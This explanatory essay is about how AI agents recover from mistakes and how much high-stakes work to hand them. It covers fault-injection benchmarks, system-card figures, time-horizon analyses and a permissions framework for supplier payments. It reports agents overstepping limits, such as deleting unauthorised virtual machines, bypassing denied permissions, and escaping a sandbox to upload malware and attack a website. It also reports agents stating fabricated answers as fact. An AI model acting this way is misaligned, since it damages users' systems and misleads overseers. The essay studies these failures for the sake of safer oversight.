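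In a hypothetical example, one agent makes a serious mistake in 40% of its runs and recovers in a quarter of those, so it passes 60% + 10% = 70% of its runs. A second agent makes a serious mistake in 90% of its runs and recovers in two thirds of those, so it passes 10% + 60% = 70%. The second agent may be better for a messy project because it recovers from a larger share of its mistakes. On a live system, though, a mistake can do harm before the agent repairs it, and the second agent makes serious mistakes in more than twice as many runs. *Recovery-Bench* showed that agents' rankings can also change when they start in damaged workspaces.

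A pass rate also counts all failures the same. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks in which a tool failed, with and without written reasoning before each action. The agents reached the right answer in 45.6% of runs with reasoning and 45.5% without. But the share of runs in which they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In the remaining runs, they reported a problem or gave no result.

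### Planting a fault

Kaynar and colleagues used fault injection, in which testers break something on purpose and record what the agent does. Jarmak recommends the method for coding agents and traces it to tests of cloud systems, where recovery actions have caused severe failures.

The researchers wrote 30 tasks that required agents to read files, query databases or call a web service in a sandbox. In each task they made one particular call fail in one of several ways, and they left another route to the answer. Nine kinds of fault and three repeats gave 2,100 runs across the four agents. Four of the faults show how much the type of failure matters:

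| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns only part of the data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Tool returns corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Tool times out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a file read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. The shop agent made the same kind of mistake when it treated a search of one folder as a search of the whole project. To check whether the partial data caused these errors, Kaynar and colleagues replaced it with a plain message that the data was unavailable and kept everything else the same. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 35.2% to 16.0%.

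Telling agents never to invent a value lowered the overall rate of false answers to 13.7%, but the rate on partial data was 40%, no better than before. The instruction can't help when an agent doesn't notice that data is missing.

The permission result depends partly on the test's rules. The researchers normally stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Changing them counts as excellent recovery in a sandbox, but on a live system the owner may have denied access for a reason. The PocketOS agent also worked around an access problem.

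*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted five kinds of fault in the instructions for a chain of arithmetic steps and ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each kind 30 times. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and recovered every time. It never recovered from misleading text in its context, conflicting results from other agents or an action taken too early. Automatic retries didn't help with these, because the fault was still there on the next attempt. Recovery also depended on wording, and the rate for tool failures fell from 100% to 70% when the task had a business setting.

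Retries work better when failures are random. In *ResiliBench*, by Ao, Min and colleagues, simulated software tools succeed 80% of the time by default, so five calls in a row all succeed only about a third of the time. A high score on a test like that mostly shows that an agent keeps trying, so it is weak evidence that the agent could recover from the kind of mistake the shop agent made.

### Blocking the planned route

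An agent may also have to abandon a sound plan because something outside its control has changed. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this using a public collection of database questions. An agent had to answer 830 questions by finding and calling the right functions among 4,450. Every question had at least two separate solutions. The harness disabled the first suitable function the agent tried and returned an error message with an instruction to try another.

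| Model | Accuracy with all functions working | Accuracy with the first route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Each model lost between 36% and 45% of its original accuracy. Much of that loss came from failed searches, since in 53% to 66% of failures the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 only the three relevant functions, blocking one of them barely lowered its accuracy. The test therefore measures how well an agent finds an alternative at least as much as whether it is willing to look for one.

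The researchers also made some questions impossible to answer by offering only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 often gave up before running out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. A benchmark with only solvable tasks would not show this difference, and might reward the agent that doesn't stop.

### Interrupting and resuming

*ContinuityBench* interrupts agents at set points in tasks from three existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, then resumes each task from the state the work had reached. Depending on the condition, the resumed agent gets a structured summary of the earlier work, that summary plus a full list of past actions, or neither. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% after an interruption.

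The summary alone beat the summary with the full list in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. That margin is weak, because if the two methods were equally good, the summary alone would still do at least this well about a quarter of the time. The result still counts against the assumption that a fuller record is always better. Since the interruption can come when the work is going well, the test measures how much an agent is set back by losing track of its work, not how well it notices mistakes.

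### Counting errors in ordinary runs

Planted faults may not resemble the mistakes an agent makes by itself. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) used a language model to label about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs across 99 coding tasks and eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and recovered from 95.0% of them, while failed runs averaged 2.71 errors and recovered from 73.5%.

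Snorkel's data only partly support its conclusion that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. Failed runs had 30% more errors than successful ones. The recovery rates are also partly circular, as in Zhao and colleagues' study, because a run that passed must have recovered from any error that would otherwise have made it fail. Snorkel also sells datasets and test environments, which it offers at the end of the post, so it gains if developers decide to train and test for recovery.

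The post doesn't discuss this, but its figures imply that failed runs contained an average of about 0.72 unrecovered errors (2.71 × 26.5%). If that average covers every failed run, at least 28% of them had no unrecovered errors, according to the labels. Those runs presumably failed because of mistakes the labels missed, such as a false belief that never produced an error message.

The comparison between models is more useful, because it separates making errors from repairing them:

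| Model | Errors per run | Recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano made errors about equally often, but Nemotron left many more of them uncorrected. Agents recovered from 85% of command-line errors, the most common kind, but only 35% of network errors, which they usually had no means of fixing.

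### Protecting and restoring the user's work

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report its abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's 2026 cards include a test of destructive actions. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI built the test after noticing that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files during a run. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

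OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models on this test and on long, difficult runs in which the agent must undo its own changes without touching the user's. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work | Reverted its own changes perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
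| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at avoiding damage but almost never cleaned up correctly, so progress on one ability doesn't guarantee progress on the other. GPT-5.5 was much better at cleaning up, a task OpenAI had trained its models on, but it still fell short in nearly half the cases.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added a score for completing the task correctly without overwriting the user's data. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on it, although they scored 0.88 and 0.83 respectively for avoiding overwrites alone. The combined score is more informative because the avoidance score gives full marks to an agent that does nothing. Earlier models had relied on extra cautious instructions, which OpenAI dropped for GPT-5.6, and this may explain part of the drop in avoidance.

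OpenAI also replayed its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it took seriously harmful unrequested actions more often than GPT-5.5, though rarely. In one real session, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later admitted that unsaved work might be gone, and stopped after the user objected.

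The September model, GPT-6 Astra, reversed this rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

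### Whether newer models recover better

Newer models are better at some parts of recovery. The clearest evidence is the rise in perfect reversion from 0.09 to 0.52, because OpenAI gave all four models the same test. However, the test measures a skill that OpenAI trained directly, and OpenAI graded its own models.

Pass rates can rise because agents make fewer mistakes, so higher pass rates don't show that agents recover better. In the tests of blocked functions, larger models scored higher overall, but their scores fell about as much as smaller models' when their first approach was blocked. Those models are old, and none was a reasoning model. Among the agents Kaynar and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4 recovered most often and gave the fewest false answers, but it stated a wrong answer as fact in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often overall (62.9% of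 runs, compared with 67.6% for DeepSeek-V4) but gave false answers more than three times as often.

Cuadron and Gupta's results on broken code suggest that much newer models still struggle with mistakes they inherit. Current models have probably become better at handling visible errors and cleaning up their own edits, but it is unclear whether they have become better at noticing silent mistakes. Rerunning one of the older tests on current models would help to find out.

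### A small test of one's own

A team that wants to know how its own agent recovers can start with ten tasks from its past work, each with a check that the agent can't see. The agent should work on copies of the files, with imitation services and no real credentials. The tester then runs each task under five conditions. For the shop's receipt task, they might be:

| Condition | What the tester plants | What a good run looks like |
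|---|---|---|
| Clean start | Nothing | The receipt shows the discount and the charge stays the same |
| Visible fault | The first test command fails with an error | The agent fixes the command or finds another way to test |
| Silent fault | The search tool leaves out the checkout folder without warning | The agent finds the checkout code by another route |
| Inherited mistake | The wrong function, altered tests and a note that nothing else uses the function | The agent restores the function and its tests |
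| Impossible task | The receipt template is in a folder the agent may not open | The agent stops and says what it needs |

The clean start is the control, as it is when diagnosing a single run. Six runs of each combination make 300 runs in all.

Testers should confirm that each fault took effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the fault was meant to return partial data, but the output couldn't be cut down, so the fault changed nothing.

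Four measures cover most of what matters, and a single score would hide the differences between them. Detection is the first step at which the agent acts on the problem. Mentioning the problem isn't enough, because an agent can remark on a strange result and then use it anyway. Automated judges also have trouble telling whether an agent used a faulty result. In *SSCBench* (2026), one judge wrongly reported that the agent had relied on faulty data in 16 of 20 runs where it had met a fault but not relied on it. The same judge made that error in only 5 of 32 runs without a fault, so testing a judge only on fault-free runs would make it look far more accurate than it is.

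Repair means that the hidden check passes and the planted damage is gone, including any altered tests. For borderline cases, *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents under mounting difficulties, counts a retry or a different route as recovery only if it can still move the task forward. Waiting, monitoring or passing the problem to a person doesn't count, so the tester should record those responses separately.

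To test honest reporting, a grader compares the agent's final message with the known answer and sorts it as correct, false or an admitted failure. These simple categories make grading more dependable. When Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges sort runs by type of behaviour, the judges agreed on 67% of them. They agreed on 94% when they compared answers with the truth instead.

Last, the tester records whether the agent stopped on the impossible tasks, how many steps it took before stopping, and whether it tried to get around the restriction. An agent that escalates immediately on every task would do well on this measure, so the tester also has to consider its results on the solvable tasks.

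Suppose the agent succeeds in 48 of 60 clean runs and 30 of 60 runs with a silent fault. The fault has lowered its success rate by 30 percentage points, eliminating more than a third of its successes. A gap that large is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Srinivasan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between attempts at the same task. At that correlation, 60 runs on ten tasks give about as much information about the agent's general success rate as 13 runs on 13 different tasks. Once there are enough repeats to compare conditions, adding tasks is therefore better than adding repeats.

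AWS recommends keeping known failures as regression tests, which a team reruns after every change to catch problems that return. For a coding agent, such changes include a new model or a new version of the harness.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Now suppose that none of the 300 runs ends in a disaster, such as the loss of a database. To see which disaster rates fit that result, let p be the true chance of a disaster in one run. The chance of 300 runs without one is

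(1 − p)^300

If p is 1%, the chance of a result this clean is 4.9%. By the usual convention, a rate is ruled out if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. A rate just under 1% passes, so the test can't rule out about 100 disasters in 10,000 runs. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the upper limit.

| Runs without a disaster | Highest rate that still fits | Disasters in 10,000 runs at that rate |
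|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Disasters can be far too rare for a small test to catch. Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a practitioner's article, cites OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 as reporting a destructive behaviour rate of 0.019% in internal simulation, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. At 0.019%, a 300-run test has about a 5% chance of showing at least one case. A tester would need about 15,800 runs for a 95% chance.

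The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's later work. Ten tasks repeated under five conditions don't fit either assumption well. For example, if none of the tasks contains a stray password, the test doesn't measure what the agent does when it finds one.

Testers need fewer runs if they put the agent directly into the dangerous situation. Suppose one run in 200 exposes an agent to a credential it shouldn't use, and it uses the credential harmfully one time in ten. That makes one harmful use in 2,000 runs, and 300 ordinary runs would miss it 86% of the time. If the tester plants a fake credential in 100 runs, about ten of them should show the harmful action. OpenAI's test with impossible tasks works the same way, which is why the rate it measured could be as high as 48%. To estimate the overall rate, the tester also needs to know how often the situation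 arises, and can estimate that by searching the records of past runs for files that contained credentials.

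## Deciding what higher-stakes work to hand over

No team can run enough tests to show that an agent will almost never cause a disaster, since even 300 clean runs can't rule out a disaster rate of one in a hundred. Whoever decides what to hand over also has to consider what happens after an agent makes a mistake. In coding, the mistake usually stays in a copy of the project until a test exposes it or a person reads the changes. Many other kinds of work have no similar stage for catching a mistake before it takes effect.

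### What coding has that other work lacks

An agent fixing a bug usually works in a sandbox, a closed-off copy where its commands can't reach anything real. The table compares this and the other protections in coding with those in three other jobs.

| Work | Safe copy | When a mistake shows | Way back | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | The sandbox | Minutes, if a test covers it | Git | A developer reads the change |
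| Running live servers | A staging copy that never quite matches | Minutes for an outage, months for a broken backup | Old versions of the software, but deleted data needs a backup | Often none |
| Paying suppliers | Test payments, which move no money | Weeks, when a supplier complains | Asking for the money back | Payments can wait in a queue |
| Changing a drug dose | None | Hours to months, and the illness itself can look the same | None for harm already done | A doctor or pharmacist |

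Some of these gaps come from how an organisation arranges the work. Nobody can simply reverse a bank transfer once the money has gone, but a company can hold its transfers for a day so that it has time to cancel any mistaken ones.

Even an unreliable agent can be useful if a person checks its work. At OpenAI, agents finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, yet the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day in October at list prices. The median researcher also said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. A failed run there mostly wastes tokens and a colleague's time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success ranged from 69% for communication tasks to 43% for building research infrastructure, and that apparently finished work could need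 substantial correction. Checking helps only if the person doing it can recognise the mistakes. A company that let such agents send payments and checked them only afterwards would lose money before anyone caught the errors.

A sandbox also protects only if it is closed. In tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, four models reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Like the shop agent, the models acted on a false premise, but theirs came from the testers.

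Feedback matters as much as the sandbox. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to a mistake instead of repeating it. Agents still seemed to struggle when they had no clear feedback or had to look for information, as is the case in much operations work.

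METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most jobs. *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay by Witkin, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few are punishing. An agent's record on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about work in which a single mistake can be irreversible.

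### How mistakes add up

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, began arguing in talks in 2023 that language models can't stay reliable over long outputs. If each token a model writes has a chance e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, and the model can't recover, then the probability that an n-token output is acceptable is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that solving this problem required a different model design.

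The same reasoning applies to an agent's steps, except that an agent can sometimes find its way back. Let r be the share of mistakes from which it recovers. Each step then leaves an unrepaired mistake with probability e(1 − r), and the run succeeds only if no step does:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table uses an agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps, or four times in an average run of 200.

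| Recovery rate | Success over 200 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 67% | 14% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% |
| 99.75% | 99% | 95% |

LeCun's conclusion follows only if agents recover from almost none of their errors. Zhao and colleagues' study of Terminal-Bench runs shows that they recover more often than that, since in most successful runs the agent recovered from at least one error. But an agent needs a very high recovery rate to be dependable over long runs. Raising the rate from 90% to 99% matters because it removes nine tenths of the unrepaired mistakes.

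In this formula, halving the number of mistakes has the same effect as halving the share that go unrepaired. Starting from 90% recovery, either change raises success over 200 steps from 67% to 82%. On a live system the two changes have different effects, because some mistakes do lasting harm as soon as the agent makes them. If h is the share of mistakes that do, the chance of a run without lasting harm is (1 − eh)^n, which does not depend on r. With h at 1%, the agent in the table does lasting harm in about 4% of its 200-step runs, however well it recovers from other mistakes. That figure can be lowered only by making fewer mistakes or by reducing h, which permissions, delays and backups all do.

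The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk, but in real runs mistakes cluster and some tasks are riskier than others. Mistakes cluster because an agent that believes something false makes further mistakes based on it. Rahman and colleagues found that about two thirds of faulty actions followed from something earlier in the run. As an example of how tasks can differ, suppose that, at 90% recovery, half of all tasks carry no risk and the other half carry twice the average risk per step. Success over 1,000 steps is then 51% instead of 14%, because the safe half always succeeds. The formula can therefore greatly underestimate success on long tasks overall while overestimating it on the riskier half, where only about 2% succeed.

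An agent's recovery rate depends on how soon something exposes its mistakes, so a rate measured in coding can't be assumed to hold for other work. An agent that recovers from 95% of its errors when it has good tests may recover from far fewer when it is paying invoices.

### Time horizons and the half-life argument

METR measures agents by their time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an agent has a given chance of completing. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

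Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried to explain why success falls as tasks get longer. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, so that its 50% horizon, h, behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, which Ord judged close enough to a third given the noise.

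Ord concluded from this that, if success requires every part of a task to go right, agents are probably not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human performance fell more slowly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord thought people might be better at correcting themselves, though he pointed out that averaging people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

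Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts a reanalysis that added a second parameter, k, to the curve. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls during a task if k is below 1. The reanalysis estimated k at about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. This makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies about 50 seconds. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than the one Ord now prefers and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which is right.

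A falling average risk can't show that agents which survive the early steps have learned to correct themselves. In an invented set of tasks, half are easy, and the agent gets through each hour of them 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets through each hour 10% of the time. The risk never changes within any task. Average success is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, so the second hour looks much safer than the first, but only because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

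Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that repeated runs can help separate the two. In the invented set, both of two attempts at the same one-hour task succeed 41% of the time, the same rate as a single attempt at a two-hour task. The figures match because the risk of failure is constant within each task. If the risk fell as a task went on, the two-hour attempt would succeed more often than the pair, and if the risk rose, it would succeed less often.

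Ruiqi Zhao compared the two figures in METR's data. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk, and the five strongest models in METR's older data set showed evidence of a rising one. Mistakes that build on each other would produce a rising risk, but so would tasks that get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The evidence for a rising risk is also weaker in the newer data set, where none of the ten strongest models showed one once the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed by having people do them. The method assumes that tasks of every length contain the same mix of easy and hard ones, which the data can't confirm. METR's curve therefore neither establishes nor refutes Ord's original inference about poor recovery.

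The repeated runs do show that failures are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Across METR's data, the runs in a set either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. A 50% horizon therefore mostly means that the agent can do some jobs of that length and not others. An operator can learn more from having the agent attempt the actual job several times than from knowing the job's length.

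The horizons themselves are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times hardly changed the rate of growth, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

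In May 2026, METR stopped trusting its measurements above 16 hours, and its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where the work requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

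The gap between benchmark and workplace is wide too. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, at four hours on METR's tasks, compared with the 16 minutes he estimates for real work inside OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be far quicker. Marcus (2026), in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard doesn't show whether a model is reliable. Nobody, including METR, has a dependable 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. People deciding whether to hand over high-stakes work need a horizon at 99% or higher, but for now they have to decide without one.

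### Better models, tighter permissions or a person's decision

One option is to wait, expecting recovery to improve along with agents' other abilities. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow the same trend as those it can measure. In its original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Growth has since sped up to a doubling about every four months. At that pace, the 99% horizon would reach a given length about two years after the 50% horizon if the risk is constant, and about three and a half years after if k stays at 0.6.

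Newer models are also less destructive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published safety tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18% to 25% of cases in one coding test, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test was harsh because the testers wrote the opening of the model's output themselves, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The improvement can reverse, since GPT-5.6 Sol took more harmful unrequested actions than its predecessor.

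Others give more weight to permissions and undo than to the model itself. Abdelwahab takes this view of the PocketOS deletion on behalf of Railway, which had reason to favor it, and Anthropic has acted on it in its own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier now monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company's October 2026 report on unintended actions supports the same approach. In most of the cases it describes, Claude met a restriction on a real website and worked around it instead of stopping, so a restriction can't be relied on if the agent is able to get around it.

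People make mistakes when they configure permissions. Anthropic found that models had used several misconfigurations in its sandboxes, though none of these led to a compromise outside them. Permissions also can't prevent an incorrect payment if it is within what the agent is allowed to do.

The remaining actions are those where someone has to judge whether a particular step is right. OpenAI says people remain central to its research, and METR's results on judgement suggest why. Railway's assistant shows the benefit of human review on a live system, since its changes take effect only when a person applies them.

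Asking a person to approve an agent's actions only helps if the person reads the requests. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless requests stops reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that people move away from approving each step as they gain experience. Experienced users let the agent act without asking more often than beginners do, and they also interrupt it more often. That seems a sensible way to supervise coding, where there is usually time to interrupt and a way to fix mistakes, but it would be a poor way to supervise bank transfers, which may allow neither.

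For most work today, permissions and undo deserve the most effort, because they limit the loss whatever caused the mistake, including a bad instruction from a person. They also leave few enough dangerous actions that a person can judge each one properly. A better model reduces how often these safeguards are needed.

### Sorting actions instead of jobs

"Can we trust an agent with our accounts?" is too broad a question to answer, because the job contains harmless actions and ruinous ones. A more useful procedure begins with a list of every action that the agent's credentials allow, whether or not anyone expects it to use them. For each action, the team asks three things:

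- **Reversibility.** Can someone put the system back as it was, make up for the mistake with a second action, or do neither?
- **Size of loss.** What is the most that one mistake could cost, and how many times could the agents repeat it?
- **Speed of detection.** Who would notice, what would they see, and how long would it take?

The last two combine into a single figure, the exposure:

exposure = loss per mistake × mistakes made before someone notices

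An action that costs €5 each time can be worse than one that costs €5,000 if the small costs go unnoticed for a year. The answers determine how much autonomy the agent gets for each action, and four levels of autonomy are enough for most purposes.

| Level | What happens | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone | The agent goes ahead and keeps a record | Reversible actions with low exposure |
| Acts after a delay | The action waits, and goes ahead unless someone cancels it | Mistakes that a second action can make up for, if they show up in a daily total |
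| Asks first | A person approves each action | Large losses, or mistakes that nobody would notice later |
| Prepares only | The agent drafts, and a person carries it out with a credential the agent doesn't have | Irreversible actions with high exposure |

Before choosing a low level, the team should see whether it can make the action easier to undo. Delaying an email by ten minutes lets someone cancel it during that time. Archiving a record instead of deleting it may move the action up two levels without making the agent less useful.

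### A worked case: paying the shop's suppliers

The online shop, now much larger, wants agents to pay its suppliers. It receives 400 invoices a day and plans to divide them among 20 copies of the same agent. About 100 of the invoices are for delivery charges of around €3.20 each, with no purchase orders to check them against.

| Action | Way back | Largest loss from one mistake | When it shows | Level |
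|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order | Read it again | None yet | At the next step | Acts alone |
| Draft a payment | Delete the draft | None yet | When someone reads the queue | Acts alone |
| Pay up to €500 to a known account | Ask for the money back | €500 | Days if too little, perhaps never if too much | Acts after a delay |
| Pay more than €500 | Ask for the money back | The whole invoice | The same | Asks first |
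| Change a supplier's bank details | Usually none, if the new account belongs to a thief | Every later payment to that supplier | Weeks, when the real supplier asks for its money | Prepares only |

For the third row, the shop can't rely on complaints to reveal its most expensive mistakes. A supplier who is paid too little complains, but one who is paid too much may not notice or may keep quiet.

One day the delivery company starts printing its charges with a comma for the decimal point, and the agent reads €3,20 as €320. Every copy runs the same model with the same instructions, so every copy makes the same mistake. The shop overpays by €316.80 on each of 100 invoices, or €31,680 a day. Each payment is under the €500 limit, so none needs approval. If nobody notices until the accounts are checked 20 working days later, the shop loses €633,600.

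If the mistakes had been independent, with each payment having a 1% chance of being misread, the shop would have seen about one strange delivery charge a day and probably fixed the cause within a week. A shared mistake may not appear for months and then appear everywhere at once, so a long clean record can mislead. Three months of correct payments show that the agents can read the old invoices, but are no evidence that they can read the new ones.

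A second copy of the agent, asked to check the first, would read the comma the same way. The shop needs a check that uses different information, and it already has the daily totals. Yesterday's delivery charges came to about €320, and today's queue is on track to reach €32,000. The one-day delay gives a person time to see today's total before any money leaves.

The shop should also cap delivery payments at, say, €1,000 a day, about three times the normal amount. The cap must cover all 20 copies together, so that payments stop after three invoices and the shop overpays by about €950. If each copy had its own €1,000 cap, each could make three wrong payments, and the shop would overpay by about €19,000. The bank or payment system should enforce the cap, so that no agent can raise it.

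A person approving every payment would probably not have caught the mistake. At a minute each, 400 requests take six hours and forty minutes, and nearly all of them are fine. By the third week the approver is approving them with little scrutiny, and a €320 delivery charge doesn't look absurd on its own. Under the levels in the table, the approver might see 30 requests a day and have five minutes for each.

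An approval request should also include the evidence needed to check it. An approver who sees only "Pay €320 to the delivery company?" can't tell whether the amount is right. Adding a picture of the invoice and the last three charges, €3.20, €3.15 and €3.20, makes the mistake obvious in seconds. The payment system should fetch those figures itself, because a summary written by the agent would repeat the agent's misreading.

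The shop can measure approval fatigue by adding a few deliberately wrong requests, marked so that the payment system will never pay them. If the approver lets through four of the first ten, approval is catching only a little over half of such mistakes, and the shop should cut the number of requests or move some actions to another level. The approver should know that such requests exist, since the aim is to find out whether the process works.

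The shop can start by letting one copy handle delivery charges, keeping the delay in place, then add copies and raise the €500 limit as the totals keep matching. It should judge each action on its own record, because a good record on delivery charges is no reason to let an agent change bank details. When a supplier changes its invoice format, one copy should process the new invoices first while the others wait. When the model changes, the shop should take the same care with every action, since all 20 copies will change at once.
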